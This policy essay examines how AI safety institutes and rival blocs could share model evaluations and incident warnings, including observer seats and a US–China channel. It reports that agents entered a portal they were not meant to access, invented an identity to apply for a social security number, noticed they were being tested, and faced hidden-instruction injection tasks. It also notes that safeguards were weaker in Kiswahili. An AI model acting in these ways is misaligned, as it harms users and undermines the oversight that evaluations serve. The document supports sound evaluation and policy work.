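Provisional adherence could give a newcomer a reason to contribute. An Indian institute, for example, could attend training and watch inspections in return for disclosing the settings it used to produce its own scores. It would get a fuller role after passing an inspection. Members would not first have to decide whether they regarded India as a friend, a question that makes political admission slow. A Chinese institute could in principle follow the same route, though members would probably find reasons to delay its inspection.

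For the more sensitive tests, the reactor programme is a better model than the chemicals system. A group could focus on one widely used open-weight model and admit only institutes that had tested it themselves. Each institute would share its results, discuss differences in private and remain free to reach its own conclusion. The group would then publish a common position on the model's main weaknesses and how users could reduce them. The Network's members have already run joint tests, so they would have relevant experience.

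Such a group would have no observers who read everything and contribute nothing, because institutes would have to contribute results to join. But this requirement would exclude institutes with few engineers and little computing power, including many in WAICO's member states. One solution is to let small institutes contribute narrow tests that the larger ones can't do well. Kenyan testers, for example, could check whether a model's safeguards still hold when someone makes a dangerous request in Swahili.

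## What has crossed bloc lines in AI so far

By early December 2026, no state seemed to have become an observer in either WAICO or the Network. WAICO's Council may not have been able to admit one yet. Yicai reported that at a briefing on 9 November, China's foreign ministry was still talking about setting up the organization and getting it running. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, invited more countries to join but did not mention observers. The Network had the same ten members in July as at its founding. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of the members' meeting in Seoul, lists no state with a lesser status.

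The direct evidence therefore concerns routes other than an observer seat. States outside the Network can read its test reports, Chinese officials and scientists have attended AI summits, Kenya belongs to both organizations, and companies and governments can warn each other directly. If these routes already provide most of what an observer would get, a seat adds little.

### Three joint tests

The Network's members have published reports on three joint tests of AI models. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025 members tested models in ten languages and on cybersecurity. In July 2025 they tested agents, meaning models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published joint test.

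Several of the languages are spoken in WAICO countries. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the multilingual test, has sections on Mandarin, Malay, Farsi and Kiswahili, so officials in China, Malaysia, Iran and Tanzania can see how well models' safeguards worked in their countries' languages. In Kiswahili, for example, models sometimes gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions.

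The agent test shows how much an outsider can learn from a published report. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the ten members ran the test, all except the United States. Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The fraud and leak tests used 156 English tasks, mostly adapted from public benchmarks, which members translated into eight other languages.

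Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third kind was innocent but easy to do carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password. The testers wrote fake tools for all the tasks, so no money moved and no passwords leaked.

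Staff in Singapore tested two agents on the tasks. Two other models graded the results, as did people fluent in each language. The larger, closed-weight agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight agent passed 23%. In the earlier test of ordinary conversations, some pass rates had reached about 99%.

The low scores don't show that most failures were harmful, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task, and sometimes if it couldn't get a tool to work. In English, agents didn't complete about 30% of the innocent tasks. Each model had only one run per language, and with 156 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 46% by about eight points either way.

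The lessons about method are more reliable. The grading models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and they were usually too lenient. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the grading models wrongly treated the request as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute in Tanzania that planned to have a model grade its Kiswahili tests now knows it should pay people to check a good share of them.

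Other problems came from the fake tools. One imitated the search function of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but didn't accept the site's usual commands, so agents kept using it wrongly. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One agent made up an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly. Another institute can avoid some of these mistakes just by reading the report.

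However, the report calls the agents only Model A and Model B, so a hospital can't tell whether its own software runs on the model that failed three-quarters of the tasks.

### Who ran the models

Even full members did very different amounts of testing. Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in each exercise, as far as the published reports show. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Several others ran their own tests. South Korean testers, for instance, tested one agent five times at each of eleven levels of randomness and found no significant difference in how safely it behaved.

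French testers changed the instructions for the grading models. Under the original instructions, a grader had to decide whether a task was malicious before judging the agent's response, although the testers already knew the answer. The French testers removed that step and added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed. An institute is much more likely to notice such a flaw if it runs the test itself.

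Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented run of a model in any of the three exercises. In February 2025, Kenya's staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and by July they had also written ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks, and the graders used Singapore's instructions. Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money can't fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues also point out that the reports don't show whether either country wanted to run models.

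In twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled a test's design, but not the computers, funding and model access it depended on, never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers who studied the projects count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. The finding is still a useful warning for a state considering an associate's seat. Kenya is a full member but has no documented evaluation run of its own, so India should get a written promise of model access before it accepts a lesser status.

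Access is not always expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, used only about 20 hours of GPU time for a speech recognition study. Testing large agents would cost more, but an associate could start with a small open-weight model on its own computers.

The Network's members tested agents in Hindi and Telugu, two of India's main languages, without an Indian institute. These were among the languages in which the models that graded the agents were least reliable, and Indian testers could help the Network find out why.

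### What a seat would add to the public guidance

Members also agreed on eight points about AI evaluations at their San Diego meeting in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* made them public two months later. The points include advice that few statisticians would dispute, such as deciding what a test is for before designing it, describing methods fully enough for others to repeat them, and reporting how uncertain the results are.

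Members had not settled how to choose between tests when money and staff are short, how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it, or how much to publish when details of a method might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report should be.

In July 2026 the Network's members completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that software grades and is detailed enough for a new institute to use. One of its main recommendations is to divide the test questions before trying to draw out a model's full ability. With 200 questions, an institute might use 4 to get familiar with the model, 150 to find the instructions that work best, and the other 46 only for the final score. If the testers tuned their instructions on all 200, they might find wording that happened to suit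 those questions and overstate what the model could do.

The guidance also tells testers to keep full logs and check for cheating, since a model with internet access may look up the answers. They should compare early results with the developer's published scores, because the company hosting a model sometimes serves a weaker version of it.

The members wrote this guidance for evaluators inside and outside the Network. But they left out tests of safeguards, in-depth tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. A government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would want these methods. The Network plans more guidance, especially on agents, so some of these methods may become public later.

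Canada's institute has suggested how the Network's members could handle sensitive test results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes three audiences for results. The public would get enough information to understand a result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, could receive more sensitive information under controls. Developers might get the full details of a weakness so they could fix it. For example, a working jailbreak could go to the developer and to government institutions like the Network's members, but not to the public.

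This is the clearest account so far of what a seat might add:

| The Network's work | What anyone can read | What a seat might add |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | The design, scores and common grading errors | The models' names, the full record of each run, and practice in running the test |
| San Diego consensus | Eight points of agreement | The same points about two months earlier |
| July 2026 guidance | How to run automated tests | A say in what the next guidance covers |
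| Findings on jailbreaks | A general description | The method itself, if members trust the reader |

The last row matters most for safety, but an observer might not get it. Canada's proposal depends on trust and a role in making AI safer, and members could easily decide that an observer from a rival state had neither. Members may not share everything with one another either. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should give the Network some kinds of information, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. An observer would probably have lower priority than the full members.

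### China at the summits and in the scientific reports

Chinese officials have attended the international AI summits from the start. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI alongside the United States and Britain. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it joined the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did sign safety commitments there, as did companies such as OpenAI and Google. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit's statement, while the United States and Britain did not.

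These declarations show that rival governments can agree on general aims, and that allies sometimes can't. They don't include any tests that an institute could run or require anyone to report incidents.

The *International AI Safety Report* brought Chinese experts closer to technical work. Its advisory panel, which included a nominee from China, could comment on drafts, but the writers and their chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decided what went into the report. A generous observer's seat would offer much the same access, with early drafts and a chance to correct them but no veto. The arrangement worked partly because the report reviews mostly public research. The Network couldn't count on the same openness if a draft described a new way to get round a model's safeguards.

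China's closest counterpart to the Network's institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched around the time of the Paris summit. It links existing organizations, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some of their methods are public too. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models.

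This structure would complicate an invitation from the Network. The association could represent China at a meeting, but the people who run the tests work for its member institutions. To compare test methods, the Network would do better to invite engineers from one of those institutions, much as individual Chinese experts joined it in San Francisco. A joint test would be a much bigger step, and no Chinese institute took part in any of the three that the Network has published.

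India also has no seat in the Network, but it hosted the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where members planned to hold their next meeting after San Diego. Indian officials could probably have met most of the Network's testers that week without applying for any status.

### Kenya and other states in both camps

Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network. SESEC lists it among the states that signed WAICO's agreement in July 2026, and UK AISI lists it among the Network's members in the same month.

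Kenyan testers have useful experience to offer WAICO. They have written fraud tasks, translated tools and graded agents' behaviour in Kiswahili, which is also a national language of Tanzania, another WAICO member. If WAICO set up a working group on testing, Kenyan staff could use their own tasks to train Tanzanian testers without revealing any other member's secrets. They could help less with running a powerful model through a difficult test, because there is no record that they have done this for the Network.

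Information could also go the other way. At WAICO meetings, Kenyan officials may learn which Chinese models other governments are putting into hospitals or tax offices, and could suggest that the Network test those models next. They might also be the first to hear from another member about a fault. Kenya could lose access to later documents if it passed on a confidential one from either organization, but neither side would gain from its double membership if it shared nothing.

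No public evidence seems to show that Kenya has passed anything between the Network and WAICO. This is weak evidence against the idea that a shared member could do so, because WAICO has barely started work. All three of the Network's joint tests took place before WAICO existed, so they don't show whether members will share methods with a state that has joined it. The next joint test will be more informative. If the other members give Kenya a smaller role than in July 2025, they may be worried about WAICO, although a shortage of money or staff could have the same effect.

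Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both blocs in a looser sense, as members of WAICO and of the Global Partnership on AI at the OECD. The partnership deals more with policy than with testing, so these states could probably share a reporting form more easily than a test method. The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Any of the three could propose that WAICO use it without breaching confidentiality, because the framework is public.

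The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's plan for AI dialogue partners could eventually put more states in this position. Turkey, a NATO member, is already one of the organization's general dialogue partners. The clause that Geopolitechs translated does not specify who could become an AI partner or what partners would receive. The plan may also change now that the organization is merging its general grades into one. No state appears to have received an AI partnership yet.

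### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the event internally by 12 August and emailed the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the event on 19 September.

Even if the model entered the portal as late as 30 June, the institute did not hear about it until 81 days later. At least 72 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email.

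The United States and Australia were both full members of the Network throughout. Membership did not get the warning to Australia's institute quickly, but nobody had promised that it would. The Network's published work is about measurement, and it has no known system for exchanging incident reports. This is discouraging for partial members, because an observer can't receive warnings through the Network if full members don't use it to send them.

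A contact point could have saved most of the last nine days. If OpenAI's staff had known to write to the institute as well as the agency, both could have started work on 10 September. A contact point would not have shortened the earlier delay, which happened before the Australian government had any message to forward. Only a deadline for the developer, or the developer's own decision to write sooner, could have done that.

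Unlike going through an organization, emailing an agency directly doesn't depend on a bloc, so OpenAI could have written to an Indian or Indonesian agency just as easily. But a company that writes only to the affected agency doesn't warn other governments whose systems might have the same weakness. An incident exchange would help most by sending those governments a short notice. One case can't show how often warnings take this long, and companies may handle more dangerous incidents faster.

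American state law wouldn't necessarily have helped. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a model's entry into a statistics portal might well not count.

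Under the act, the emergency office and the state's attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but foreign governments aren't on the list. California officials therefore have no clear authority to send a report to Australia or India, although federal officials might forward one, and the developer can write to a foreign government directly. The emergency office must publish yearly summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymous and come far too late to serve as warnings.

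California could make the law more useful abroad with a small change that lets its emergency office notify any foreign government whose systems were affected by a reported incident. The notice would be short and leave out the developer's trade secrets, and the government wouldn't need a seat in the Network to receive it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is still loosely defined. The two governments have not said publicly which incidents are serious enough to report, or who will staff the channel at each end. They also planned a round of talks for November, but it isn't clear whether the talks took place.

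There is a good case that a direct channel between the American and Chinese governments could replace partial membership for the most dangerous incidents. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a warning would reach the states best able to act on it. Neither government would have to persuade the Network's other nine members or WAICO's other 37 to let a rival in. They could also limit a report to a few officials, which should make both more willing to send one. If an American AI agent started attacking Chinese power companies, officials in Beijing would want to call Washington at once, and a working group meeting they had been invited to observe months later would be too late to help.

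But the channel can only pass on what governments know. Suppose the OpenAI model had entered a Chinese statistics portal instead of an Australian one. If OpenAI had waited just as long to tell anyone outside the company, American officials would have had nothing to report for most of the summer. China has stricter deadlines for some of its own incidents. Since November 2025, it has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, but Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to tell the United States.

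The missing definitions could be just as serious. Without a threshold for reporting, an official can always avoid reporting an embarrassing incident by deciding that it wasn't important enough. An official who reports too much may look alarmist or reveal how closely the government watches its own companies. The two governments could agree on a few examples in advance, such as an agent that copies itself to foreign computers or a model that helps someone attack a hospital. They would also need to name an office on each side that can answer at night and understands the technical details.

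Partial membership could complement the channel, because engineers who had compared test methods in a working group would already share some vocabulary and know whom to ask for a log file. They could also help write the thresholds. Similarly, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea in 1972, naval officers from both sides met every year to review what had happened, without either side joining the other's alliance.

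A bilateral channel also leaves out almost everyone who uses the models. If a Chinese model failed in an Indonesian hospital, Chinese officials might not think it worth a call to Washington, and even if they called, no hospital in India would hear about it. The dialogue could also let American and Chinese experts compare test methods, but Kenyan and Indian testers would have to wait for somebody to publish the results.

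Political disputes can also interrupt the channel. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks with the United States, including the regular meetings on safety at sea. An AI dialogue could end the same way, just when the two governments most needed to tell an accident from an attack. If engineers from both countries belonged to a multilateral testing group, they would have another way to reach each other, unless its members suspended it over the same dispute.
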